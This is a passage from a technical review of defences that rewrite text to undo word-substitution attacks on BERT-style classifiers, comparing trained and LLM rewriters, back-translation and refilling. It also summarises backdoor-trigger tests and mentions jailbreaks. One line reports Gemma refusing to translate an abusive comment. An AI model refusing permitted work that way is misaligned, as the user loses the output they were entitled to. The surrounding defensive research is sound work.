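Instead of using a translation system or masked language model, a developer can train a model specifically to undo attacks, or prompt a general-purpose large language model to reword the text. A trained rewriter changes clean text very little but needs examples of attacks to learn from. A prompted model needs no training, and it has restored most labels in tests where the attacker could not adapt to it. A defender who can afford to run a large model on every text could also have that model assign the labels directly.

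### A model trained to reverse TextFooler

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) introduced ATINTER, short for Adversarial Text Interceptor and Rewriter. ATINTER is a version of T5, a Google language model that takes one text as input and produces another. The main experiments used a T5 with 220 million parameters.

1. Run TextFooler on every text in the classifier's training set and save the text after each swap.
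2. Pair each saved version, finished or not, with the original text.
3. Pair each original with itself.
4. Train T5 to produce the second text of each pair from the first.

The paper illustrates this with a review that begins "an already thin story boils down to surviving invaders", which BERT labels negative with a probability of 0.7. Changing "thin" to "lean" lowers the probability to 0.55. Changing "boils" to "boiled" then makes the label positive. T5 learns to restore the original from either altered version. The version with one swap still gets the right label, but Gupta and colleagues include it because every swap in the attack lowers that label's probability. The pairs of identical texts teach the model to leave clean text unchanged.

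ATINTER was tested on BERT classifiers for four datasets. The attacks could make unlimited queries to the defended system. Each cell gives the figure without ATINTER, followed by the figure with it.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 92.0% | 4.8 → 24.0% | 13.4 → 22.9% | 33.9 → 34.2% | 31.3 → 40.5% | 18.6 → 25.3% |
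| MR | 84.2 → 84.3% | 10.7 → 21.1% | 18.7 → 26.4% | 38.4 → 38.6% | 37.3 → 45.7% | 22.3 → 32.5% |
| MNLI | 83.5 → 83.0% | 1.1 → 16.1% | 2.4 → 10.9% | 19.3 → 20.4% | 4.2 → 9.7% | 4.2 → 9.5% |
| AG News | 94.9 → 94.7% | 18.2 → 73.0% | 43.2 → 63.9% | 84.8 → 87.3% | 47.7 → 63.9% | 38.9 → 49.7% |

The attack columns show the share of attacks that failed, which is slightly higher than after-attack accuracy. On SST-2, for example, 24.0% of attacks failed and clean accuracy was 92.0%, so after-attack accuracy was about 22%.

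ATINTER lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point, less than in most tests of back-translation or mask refilling. It protected well on AG News but poorly on the other datasets. It helped somewhat against attacks it was not trained on, even DeepWordBug's misspellings, but did almost nothing against BAE. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because BAE and TextFooler draw their substitutes from different sources.

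Only 24% of attacks on SST-2 failed against ATINTER, which is low compared with other results on that dataset, but these tests were unusually hard. Gupta and colleagues ran the same tests on ADFAR, which rewrites flagged texts with synonyms, and only 19.5% of TextFooler's attacks on SST-2 failed. ADFAR's developers had reported an after-attack accuracy of 75.6%, and much of that difference must come from the attack settings. ATINTER did a little better than ADFAR on SST-2 and clearly better on AG News, where ADFAR reached 58.3%.

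### Moving a trained rewriter to another classifier or task

A rewriter trained on attacks against one classifier can protect others that do the same task. Gupta and colleagues put the ATINTER rewriter they had trained for BERT on SST-2 in front of three other classifiers without retraining it. The share of TextFooler's attacks that failed rose from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT. The gain for RoBERTa was slightly larger than for BERT. The rewriter probably transfers because TextFooler makes similar swaps whichever classifier it attacks.

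The ATINTER rewriter trained on SST-2 worked less well on new tasks. On AG News it raised the share of failed attacks from 18.2% to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for an ATINTER trained on news. On MNLI it raised the share only from 1.1% to 2.8%. On MR, which, like SST-2, consists of film reviews, it reached 29.3% and beat the rewriter trained on MR itself. MR has about 10,000 training texts and SST-2 has 67,000, so the amount of attack data seems to matter more than an exact match with the dataset.

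Larger rewriters also did better. Against TextFooler on SST-2, the share of failed attacks was 11% with 60 million parameters, 24% with 220 million, 31% with 770 million and 39% with 3 billion. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed. Only the largest model helped noticeably against BAE, raising the share of failed attacks from 34% to 43%.

A developer who can't run an attack on the training set can instead train a rewriter on random word substitutions, though this is less effective. Gupta and colleagues replaced 15% of the words in 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with random neighbours from a set of word embeddings, then trained T5 to restore the original sentences. Used alone, this model raised the share of failed attacks from 4.8% to only 9.6%. Training on random substitutions evidently does little to prepare a model for the substitutions used in real attacks.

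### Prompting GPT-3.5 to repair the text

*Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) replaced the trained rewriter with a prompt to GPT-3.5. The prompt casts the model as a teacher marking a quiz, with the attacked text as the question and the classifier's wrong label as the student's answer. It also supplies the correct label and instructs the model to write a new sentence that keeps the meaning but will receive that label.

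On AG News, with a BERT classifier and up to 50 candidate words per position, accuracy after the TextFooler attack rose from 19.4% to 81.3%. On IMDB, it rose from 2.8% to 73.5%. These results provide little evidence of how well the defence would work in practice, because they depend on knowing the correct label, which a real defender would not have.

Moraffah and colleagues also tried two other prompts on AG News. One omitted the instruction to aim for the correct label, and accuracy was 78%. They conclude that the method works when the correct label is unknown, but this prompt still states that the text has been attacked and probably still includes the wrong label. Knowing the wrong label would rule out one of the four AG News topics, and in a task with only two labels it would reveal the correct one. The other prompt only asked for a paraphrase, and accuracy was 52.7%.

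The paraphrase result is the best evidence of how well GPT-3.5 can defend a classifier. It is about the same as the 53.5% that MaskPure reached using BERT to refill masked words, but MaskPure faced a harder test because the attack could query the defended classifier. Moraffah and colleagues attacked the texts first and rewrote them afterwards. Their own comparison with mask refilling has the same problem, because they compare their 81.3% with a figure of 34.9% copied from Li, Song and Qiu, whose attack also queried the defence. Moraffah and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean texts after rewriting.

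One of their news items shows that a rewrite can restore the correct label and still leave substituted words in place. TextFooler had changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa", and the classifier's label changed from science to world news. GPT-3.5's rewrite kept the altered phrase but opened with the police warning about a phishing email scam, and the classifier returned to science with 99.4% confidence. GPT-3.5 may have put the technical words first because its prompt included the correct label.

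In a separate test, GPT-3.5 was also weak against word swaps. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024), a paper on reworded item texts in a recommender system, reports results from asking the model to find and correct suspicious wording. The model was good at repairing misspellings and inserted punctuation, but had limited success against TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

### Three rewrites from GPT-4o and a vote

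Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a stronger model, and told it nothing about labels. In separate prompts, they asked it to paraphrase the text in plain, neutral wording, to summarise it, and to translate it into another language and back. The classifier labelled all three versions, and the majority label became the output. If all three labels differed, they used the summary's label.

They also built a version that runs locally. They collected GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 ordinary sentences from the internet and trained three copies of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to imitate them. Unlike ATINTER, these models were not trained on attacked texts.

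| Dataset and classifier | Defence | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After PWWS | After DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | None | 91.70% | 4.69% | 12.27% | 15.52% |
| | ATINTER | 90.97% | 24.19% | 24.91% | 26.35% |
| | GPT-4o, three votes | 92.06% | 79.06% | 81.95% | 89.53% |
| | GPT-2, three votes | 88.81% | 74.01% | 76.53% | 85.92% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | None | 94.58% | 17.33% | 41.52% | 32.85% |
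| | ATINTER | 93.86% | 74.37% | 63.54% | 43.68% |
| | GPT-4o, three votes | 92.42% | 86.28% | 90.25% | 87.36% |
| | GPT-2, three votes | 88.81% | 81.95% | 86.28% | 78.34% |

The caption in the paper's main text labels the upper set of numbers as RoBERTa on AG News, but the discussion and the appendix label them as BERT on SST-2. The caption is almost certainly wrong, since the appendix has a separate set for RoBERTa on AG News.

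The percentages all fit a test set of 277 texts, so the apparent gain in clean accuracy on SST-2, from 91.70% to 92.06%, is a single text. The gains on attacked texts are far too large to be chance. The GPT-2 models lost 3 to 6 points of clean accuracy but came within about 5 points of GPT-4o against TextFooler, so they are worth considering for an operator who can't send texts to an outside company.

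Summarising worked best of the three on attacked texts, though it sometimes did more harm to clean ones. A summary keeps the main point and drops details, presumably including some of the attacker's words.

Jiang and colleagues report separate results for back-translation only in bar charts. In the chart they discuss, each of the three methods brought accuracy back to over 75%. They label that chart RoBERTa on AG News, but they also write that the attacks had cut accuracy to below 20%, which fits the SST-2 numbers better. If the chart shows SST-2, back-translation recovered at least 81% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler. A dedicated translation system recovered 72% in tests by Wang, Bao and colleagues. A large language model may therefore work at least as well as a dedicated system for back-translation, although the attacks differed in strength.

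It's also unclear how much translating GPT-4o did. The prompt doesn't specify a pivot language and requires only the final English sentence, so GPT-4o could have paraphrased the English directly, and the output wouldn't show it.

### Why ATINTER looks strong in one paper and weak in the other

ATINTER's results are nearly the same in both papers. Against TextFooler on SST-2, Gupta and colleagues measured 24.0% and Jiang and colleagues measured 24.19%. On AG News, the figures are 73.0% and 74.37%, although the classifiers differ. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the wrong caption, which makes ATINTER appear to fall from 73% to 24% on the same dataset.

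In the first paper, every rival defence also faced attacks that queried the defended system, and none exceeded 20% against TextFooler on SST-2. GPT-4o had an easier test. Jiang and colleagues prepared the attacked texts in advance and then had GPT-4o rewrite them, so the attacker never saw how the defended system responded.

They don't state which kind of test ATINTER received. The close match with the earlier results suggests that the attack could query it. A success rate of 24% would also be surprisingly low if ATINTER had only had to repair finished TextFooler texts, since it was trained for that task. If the attack could query ATINTER, the 55-point gap on SST-2 reflects both a better rewriter and an easier test, and the numbers don't show how much each contributes. Running both rewriters on the same saved texts, and then letting the attack query each of them, would settle the question.

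### Diffusion language models as refillers

Masked diffusion language models learn to restore texts with any share of the words hidden, and they fill the gaps over several steps. They should therefore refill masked words better than BERT at high masking rates.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They mask or replace random tokens, then clean up the text with either a prompted language model or a diffusion language model. However, they aim to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into producing harmful output. The June 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists no defence that uses a diffusion language model to protect a text classifier, so the idea appears to be untested against word substitutions.

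Other recent work on rewriting has also moved to different problems. For example, *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes language models that rewrite training data to remove backdoors. The prompted rewriters in this section date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much more capable. But as with translation, a more faithful rewrite is not necessarily a better defence.

### Letting the large model classify the text

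The usual argument for a small classifier is cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-family models with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets, including IMDB, SST-2 and AG News. The fine-tuned models were about as accurate or more accurate, and 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster.

That saving disappears if a large model rewrites every text first. Classifying a text directly with GPT-4o costs less than having it write three rewrites, because the classification requires only one label, while each rewrite is about as long as the text or somewhat shorter.

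Accuracy is a better reason to keep the small classifier. Fine-tuning teaches it how a particular dataset distinguishes between categories such as business and technology news, which a prompt may not convey. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports clean accuracy on AG News of 81.6% for a Llama model and 75.0% for a Mistral model. RoBERTa scored 86.28% on news items that TextFooler had attacked and GPT-4o had then rewritten. Large models have little or no disadvantage on sentiment classification, where the labels need less explanation.

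Large models also resist crude rewording well. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An older attack, which has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase according to fixed instructions, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. Their own attack rewrites the text over up to eight rounds, using an analysis of why the classifier chose its label. It fooled GPT-4o on 47 to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset. Some of these successes are doubtful, since the rewritten hate speech was often milder than the original.

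Model size matters in some tests. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) describes mathematics problems disguised as programming tasks. When the disguise affected only the wording, GPT-5 recognised 98% of the problems and the smaller GPT-5-Nano 93%. When the whole problem looked like a bug report, GPT-5 recognised 64% and GPT-5-Nano 34%.

But a stronger model isn't always harder to fool. *ZeroGAR* (2026) covers systems that classify items in a network partly by their text. Under attacks on the text, systems built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B lost over 22% of their accuracy, compared with 16% for those built on the older Vicuna 7B. The paper attributes this to better models relying more on what the text means, so misleading text affects them more.

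*CluCERT* (2025) combines rewriting with direct classification. Its method masks random words, replaces them with similar ones, has a large language model classify many copies altered this way and outputs the most common label. Simple paraphrasing was much less effective in tests by Sultana and colleagues. It restored the right label for only 1 to 25% of the texts from their strongest attack, and for under 5% of the hateful and toxic ones. Language models are trained to avoid offensive output, so they tend to soften such texts when paraphrasing them. This makes a prompted rewriter a poor choice for content moderation, because it may remove the offensive content that the classifier is meant to detect.

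A detector reduces the computation needed, because the large model then handles only the flagged texts, fewer than one in twenty in the earlier film-review example. The large model could rewrite those texts for the small classifier or label them itself. No test appears to compare the two on the same attacked texts. Labelling is the simpler option to try first for sentiment, but rewriting keeps the benefit of the small classifier's training when the categories are hard to describe in a prompt.

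## What rewriting costs in meaning, fluency, accuracy and time

Every rewrite takes computing time and may change the text's meaning, even if the text hasn't been attacked. Many of these changes don't affect the label, since a clearly favourable review stays favourable after a few clumsy substitutions. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked text, therefore understates the damage to the text. How much the unmeasured damage matters depends on the task.

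### Lost emotion and shifted meaning

Back-translation tends to weaken the emotion in a text. Troiano, Klinger and Padó (2020), in *Lost in Back-Translation*, translated English texts into German or Russian and back, then compared an emotion classifier's scores before and after. One dataset had about 7,000 short descriptions of emotional events, a fifth of them kept for testing. The probability of a text's main emotion fell by an average of 0.13 for fear and up to 0.22 for shame, with similar drops for German and Russian. In 387 texts, roughly a quarter of the test set, the top emotion changed.

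Any rewording would cause some of this fall, because Troiano and colleagues grouped the texts by their highest-scoring emotion, and a score chosen for being the highest tends to drop when anything about the text changes. Their classifier was also only moderately accurate. Still, their examples, all translated through German, show real changes of meaning.

| Original | After the round trip | Classifier's emotion |
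|---|---|---|
| I feel disgusted with the bootlickers | I loathe the bootleggers | disgust → sadness |
| I had to vomit | I vomited | disgust → shame |
| I was going to knock down a pedestrian | I was trying to push a pedestrian over | fear → anger |
| When a person that I like … got near to me | If a person I like … approached me | joy → fear |

The first example loses an idiom, and the third turns a near-accident into an attempt. In the last, a past event becomes hypothetical, probably because the German word "wenn" can mean "when" or "if". Three of the four changes swap one negative emotion for another, which would not affect a classifier that only separates positive from negative, so emotion labels are more fragile than sentiment labels.

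Translation with more recent models still loses some emotion. Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 7,386 Reddit comments labelled with 22 emotions. F1, a score that penalises both missed and false labels, fell by 2.9 to 4.9 points on average, depending on the translator, the prompt and the classifier. With the best combination, the loss was 1.3 points through Spanish, 2.4 through German, 2.7 through French, 3.0 through Italian and 4.0 through Polish. Some emotions lost much more. Even through Spanish, F1 fell by 11.7 points for amusement and 10.2 for anger. Telling the models to preserve emotion, tone and intensity barely changed the scores for one model and slightly lowered them for the other two.

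Some errors come from words with several meanings. One comment began "Sad", and EuroLLM, the best of the three translators, returned "Garden", because "sad" is also the Polish word for an orchard. According to Wiśniewski and Czudy, *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts* (2023) found that Google Translate failed to preserve the emotion in more than half of the translations, mainly because of negations and ambiguous words. Losing a "not" is probably the most harmful single error for a sentiment classifier.

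Gemma, another of the three translators, sometimes refused to translate. It replaced one abusive comment with the remark "This is a curse-laden and offensive phrase". A filter for abusive comments would then classify Gemma's polite description instead of the abuse.

*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) compares machine and human translations of fiction and finds that their emotional differences are concentrated at the emotional high points. If the same holds for reviews, translation may do more damage to the sentence that gives the verdict, which matters most, than to the plot summary around it.

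To preserve emotion in translation, Troiano and colleagues generated 50 back-translations of each text and kept the one whose emotion score was closest to the original's. This cut the average loss for anger from 0.21 to 0.04. The method is risky as a defence because the target score comes from the text as received. If an attacker has already changed the label and the defender ranks the candidates with the victim classifier, the defender will choose the rewrite that best preserves the wrong label. Ranking with a second classifier is safer because many attacked texts fool only the classifier they were made for.

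### Drift over repeated translation

Errors add up when a text is translated many times. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item, translated through Thai by Llama 3.1 8B, was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrote off a £50,000 car. After two round trips, the car in the translation was only damaged. After ten, the fine was in dollars and a bus had received it. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

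A defender normally makes one round trip, so most of this drift doesn't apply. It matters more for defences that translate through a chain of languages, as Dong and colleagues do when they need more versions. The effect of drift also depends on the task. The last version of the lorry example is still about a road accident, so a topic classifier might well label it correctly, but a fact-checking system would be checking a different claim.

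Mohamed and colleagues measured the rate of drift by splitting each version into single claims and having another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check them against the original. On news items translated by Llama, facts disappeared 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. German was almost as good as French, and Chinese fell between German and Thai. The researchers suggest that drift is worse in languages the model saw less often in training. Stricter prompts reduced the drift, and so did lowering the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. At a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly over the first two round trips and then held steady.

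### Refills that reverse the meaning

A masked language model chooses words that fit the sentence, and a word with the opposite meaning often fits just as well. *Contextual Augmentation* (Kobayashi, 2018) gives the example "the actors are fantastic". With "fantastic" hidden, a language model assigns high probabilities to "bad" and "terrible" as well as to "good" and "entertaining". The model's top ten replacements for "the" also include "no", which would give "no actors are fantastic".

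Kobayashi wanted to create extra training data by replacing words in labelled sentences, and a reversed sentence would have carried the wrong label. The solution was label-conditioned refilling, which gives the model the label along with the surrounding words. An ordinary model estimates

p(word | the rest of the sentence),

and the label-conditioned one estimates

p(word | the rest of the sentence, label).

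The model's suggested replacements for "fantastic" were "funny", "honest", "good" and "entertaining" when the label was "positive", and "tired", "forgettable", "bad" and "dull" when it was "negative". Its suggestions for "actors" hardly changed with the label. The effect on the trained classifiers was small. A convolutional network's accuracy, averaged over six tasks, was 77.5% without extra data, 78.0% with ordinary refills and 78.2% with label-conditioned ones.

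*Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) trains BERT to predict a hidden word from both the context and the sentence's label. This requires enough labelled text, and *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) warns that the refilled words may no longer match the label when training data is scarce.

Label-conditioned refilling needs the correct label, which a defender doesn't have. Using the victim classifier's output instead would help the attacker, because after a successful attack the refilling model would choose words that fit the wrong label. The defender could refill the text once for each possible label, but the classifier would tend to return whichever label the refilling model had been given. The GPT-3.5 prompt that included the correct label also relied on information a defender wouldn't have.

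Using several copies is the more practical protection. Suppose a review's verdict depends on one adjective, and the model always replaces it with its opposite when it is masked. At a masking rate of 30%, a single refilled copy gets the wrong label 30% of the time. With 11 copies masked independently, the majority label is wrong only if at least six of them mask the adjective, which happens about 8% of the time. In practice the risk is lower because the model will often choose a harmless word, but a short text with one decisive word remains the worst case for refilling.

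### Fluent translations and broken refills

Back-translated text usually reads well, because translation systems learn to write whole sentences. In *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022) show several rewrites of a comment advising someone to make "a few different choices" to "get yourself where you want to be". Back-translation through German changed only "get" to "find". BERT, filling one gap at a time, changed "different" to "hard", which is just as fluent but alters the advice. Random WordNet synonyms produced "grow yourself where you neediness to be".

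Refilled text reads much worse when the model fills many gaps at once. In the film-review example that Li, Song and Qiu print, one refilled copy has "petrocochemical" for "petrochemical", another has "power skateboards" for "powerboards", and a third contains "working out of them on skateboards". Part of the damage comes from the attack. TextFooler had already produced "to knows that oils can not last endless" in a long failed attempt to change the label, so the model was working from broken English. An ordinary review should read better after refilling, but Li, Song and Qiu show no refilled copies of one.

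Poor English matters less for a defence than for a translation service, since only the classifier uses the rewrite. The operator should keep the original for display, records and appeals. Broken text is a problem mainly when it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and training on refilled copies can help.

### Accuracy lost on ordinary text

Back-translation lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 1.1 points in tests by Wang, Bao and colleagues, but *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports a drop of 9.5 points in the backdoor tests described earlier. In those tests, accuracy also fell from 84.3% to 79.2% on MNLI and by about four points on spam detection.

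These larger losses come from a different kind of test, in which the attacker had planted a rare string, "cf", in the training data and the translation was meant to remove it. The classifier was about as accurate on clean text as one trained on untouched data, so the planting doesn't explain the losses. The choice of translation system and test texts probably matters more. The system was built to produce varied wording, which makes changes more likely. The SST-2 test texts came from that dataset's training portion, which contains many fragments, such as "The extravagant confidence of the exiled aristocracy". A fragment gives the translator little context and leaves the classifier little other evidence when a word changes.

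Refilling lowered accuracy even more in those tests, to 82.2% on SST-2 and 58.8% on MNLI, with BERT replacing half of the words in a single copy. It fell most on MNLI, probably because whether one sentence follows from another can depend on almost any word. Typical defences are much gentler, hiding 20 to 30% of the words and using about ten copies. Li, Song and Qiu's defence worked this way and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points on IMDB and AG News.

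Training the classifier on back-translated text recovers some of the loss. In the same backdoor tests, it raised clean accuracy from 85.8% to 87.4% on SST-2 and from 79.2% to 82.1% on MNLI.

Sagar and colleagues compared both methods on 5,000 Wikipedia comments, which a BERT classifier sorted into toxic and not toxic. This was also a backdoor test. The attacker had trained the classifier to give a chosen label whenever every word in a certain set appeared, so removing any one of them stopped the attack. Each method made one rewritten copy per comment, and all except back-translation changed 30% of the words, excluding stop words such as "the". The similarity column compares each text with its rewrite, and a score of 1 means they have the same sentence vector.

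| Rewriting | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Similarity | Minutes for 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 99.2% | – | – |
| Back-translation (German) | 79.9% | 43.4% | 0.849 | 141.9 |
| Mask refilling | 81.2% | 34.8% | 0.853 | 37.5 |
| Synonyms, same part of speech | 81.5% | 22.7% | 0.826 | 25.4 |
| Synonyms, any part of speech | 80.2% | 27.0% | 0.811 | 0.3 |
| One letter deleted per word | 80.4% | 34.1% | 0.801 | 0.1 |

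Back-translation lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and refilling lowered it by 1.3, though with 5,000 texts some of that difference could be due to chance. Simple synonym replacement did at least as well as either method. The attack-success figures are weak evidence about word-substitution attacks, because deleting a trigger is easier than undoing several swaps. The clean-accuracy figures are more relevant because they come from texts without triggers.

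### What similarity and fluency scores miss

Papers often report an automatic score to show that a rewrite keeps the meaning. These scores are easy to compute, but all of them can miss a change that reverses the label.

BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words a rewrite shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1. It penalises good paraphrases but falls little when one word is replaced by its opposite. If a rewrite changes "good" to "bad" in the middle of a 20-word review, it still shares 19 of 20 single words, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 sequences of four. Its BLEU score is the geometric mean of those shares, 0.86. Ordinary back-translations scored only 0.44 in tests by Sagar and colleagues. When Troiano and colleagues restored most of the lost emotion, BLEU rose only from 0.49 to 0.51.

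BERTScore compares the vectors that BERT computes for each word in its context, so synonyms score well. But swapping a word for its antonym may barely lower the score, because antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in the same kinds of sentence and can have similar vectors. Mohamed and colleagues used BERTScore but checked the facts separately.

The table above measures similarity by comparing one sentence-embedding vector for each whole text. Back-translation had the second-highest similarity of the five rewrites but the lowest clean accuracy, so a high average similarity does not reliably show that labels survive. COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations, has a similar limit. Wiśniewski and Czudy found that EuroLLM's COMET score was about 0.88 through Spanish and 0.86 through Polish, although the Polish route lost three times as much emotion.

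Perplexity can be measured without a reference text. A high value can reveal refills that don't fit the sentence, but perplexity can miss a change in meaning, because "a bad film" is as predictable as "a good film". It can also miss text that an attacker has added. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, only three of the 100 training sentences with the highest perplexity contained the planted string.

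Defenders mainly need to know whether a person would give the rewrite the same label as the original. The victim classifier alone can't establish this, because it may mislabel a faithful but clumsy rewrite or miss a real reversal of meaning. A sensible check is to have people label a few hundred ordinary texts and their rewrites without knowing which is which. If none of 200 rewrites changes the label, the true rate of label changes is probably below 1.5%, the standard 95% upper bound. Human checks are most valuable for short texts, emotion labels, and tasks where negation or a single fact decides the label.

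### Classifiers that depend on style

Rewriting is a poor defence for a classifier that judges how a text is written. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested this on detectors of machine-written text. They had a language model paraphrase 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents five times each before scoring. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

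| Detector and documents | AUROC without paraphrasing | AUROC with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, clean | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, machine texts already paraphrased by an attacker | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Paraphrasing replaced the authors' styles with the paraphraser's, so the gap between the average Fast-DetectGPT scores of machine-written and human-written documents shrank from 4.80 to 1.18.

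Back-translation can also make detectors mistake human writing for machine-generated text. Shill and Nandi set the RADAR detector to flag 1% of untouched human texts, and it flagged 37% of human texts after back-translation. *Kallima* describes a possible cause, which is that text tends to become more formal after a round trip. A classifier can learn to recognise this change, so even a faithful translation may affect a task that depends on tone.

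These detectors need some protection from word swaps. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered the AUROC of Binoculars, one of the strongest detectors in the study, by 0.18. The AUROC of two trained classifiers fell by less than 0.03 under the same attack, so switching detectors may be better than rewriting the text for this task.

### Running time

Translation is slow because the system writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and each step depends on the last. A masked language model can fill every gap in a copy in a single pass. The table shows the work needed for one 40-word text, assuming at least one step per translated word.

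| Set-up | Translations | Translation steps, one after another | Refilling passes | Classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One pivot language | 2 | 80 or more | 0 | 1 |
| Three pivot languages | 6 | 240 or more | 0 | 3 |
| 11 refilled copies | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

A graphics card can process the 11 copies in parallel, so the delay may be little longer than for one. The three pivots can also run at the same time if all the models fit in memory, which brings the delay back to about 80 steps. But the two directions of a round trip can't overlap, because the second translates the output of the first.

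In tests by Sagar and colleagues, back-translation took 1.7 seconds per text and refilling took 0.45 seconds. Both could have been faster. They attribute the back-translation time to a slow part of the translation software, and their refilling program ran a separate pass for each masked word. Filling all of a text's gaps in one pass would let a defender process 11 copies of a 40-word text in about as many passes as that program needed for one copy.

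Newer software has greatly reduced the time needed to translate in bulk. Wiśniewski and Czudy made 30 back-translated versions of each of their 7,386 comments, more than 220,000 round trips, in about two hours on one consumer graphics card. Each round trip took at most 33 milliseconds on average, because the two hours also included training the emotion classifiers. Their translation models were far larger than those Sagar and colleagues used, though the comments were probably shorter. A single request would take longer than this large-batch average, since the model has to generate both translations word by word.

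Batching and smaller models are the obvious ways to save time, and a detector can reserve rewriting for suspicious texts.

### How common attacks must be

Rewriting raises overall accuracy only if attacks are common enough to make up for the loss on ordinary text. Let *c* be the number of accuracy points lost on clean texts, *g* the number gained on attacked texts, and *a* the share of incoming texts that are attacked. The overall change is

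*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *c*,

which is positive when

*a* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

With a loss of 2 points and a gain of 50, the break-even share is about 4%. With the 9.5-point loss from the SST-2 backdoor test and the same gain, it is 16%. The next table applies the formula to results from earlier sections.

| Defence and test | *c* | *g* | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation on SST-2, TextFooler prepared in advance (Wang, Bao and colleagues) | 1.1 | 40.4 | 2.7% |
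| One element refilled by a masked language model, same test | 6.4 | 21.0 | 23.4% |
| Three GPT-2 rewrites on SST-2, TextFooler prepared in advance (Jiang and colleagues) | 2.9 | 69.3 | 4.0% |
| Ten refilled copies on IMDB, TextFooler with K = 50 (Li, Song and Qiu) | 1.1 | 48.2 | 2.2% |
| Ten refilled copies on AG News, same attack | 1.4 | 15.5 | 8.3% |

Even the lowest of these shares is high for a service that is rarely attacked. If only 1% of texts are attacked, applying any defence in the table to all texts would cause more errors than it prevents. Rewriting only the texts that a detector flags lowers *c*, but it also lowers *g* because the detector misses some attacks.

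The formula weights all errors equally. If a successful attack does *w* times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary text, the break-even share becomes *c* / (*c* + *w* × *g*). With a 2-point loss (*c*) and a 50-point gain (*g*), raising *w* from 1 to 10 lowers the break-even share from about 4% to 0.4%. That weight might be justified for a fraud filter, but probably not for a news classifier.

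Both the accuracy lost on clean texts and the accuracy gained on attacked ones need careful measurement. A loss of one point on 1,000 clean texts is only ten texts, so a developer should use several thousand. The gain depends on the attack, and it can almost vanish when the attacker can query the defended system. If back-translation still lowered accuracy on clean texts by 1.1 points but raised it on attacked texts by only one, more than half of all incoming texts would have to be attacked before it improved overall accuracy.

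## Testing the defence against attackers who can see it

Accuracy after an attack depends on both how well the defence repairs text and what the attacker could see. Researchers run three kinds of test, each of which should be harder to pass than the last.

- In a fixed-example test, the tester attacks the undefended classifier, saves the altered texts and runs the defence on them afterwards. The attacker never encounters the defence.
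- In a defence-in-the-loop test, the attack program submits every trial text to the defended system and uses the scores that come back. The program is still a standard one such as TextFooler, so it treats the defended system as an ordinary classifier.
- In an adaptive test, the attacker also knows how the defence works and changes the search to get round it.

| Test | Defences tested this way |
|---|---|
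| Fixed examples | Back-translation through Spanish, German and French; Mask-Defense; the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rewriters |
| Defence in the loop | Mask refilling with averaged scores; MaskPure; ATINTER; the detector followed by three rewrites |
| Adaptive attacker | Back-translation; random synonyms behind a detector; RMLM |

Results in this table are not comparable across rows, and often not within a row either. Mask-Defense's 79% on AG News is measured only on texts that TextFooler had attacked successfully, while MaskPure's results are measured on all test texts, including those on which the attack failed.

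The defender's knowledge of the attack also affects the results. Li, Xu and colleagues (*Searching for an Effective Defender*, 2021) tested SAFER, which classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonyms swapped in. Under the TextFooler attack, its accuracy on AG News was 31.8% with its own synonym list and 46.6% with the attacker's list, which a real defender wouldn't have.

### When the harder test gives the higher score

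Wang, Bao and colleagues ran the first two tests on the same defences, using BERT on SST-2. Each table cell gives accuracy on fixed examples, then accuracy when the attack runs against the defended model.

| Rewriting | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 11.8% |
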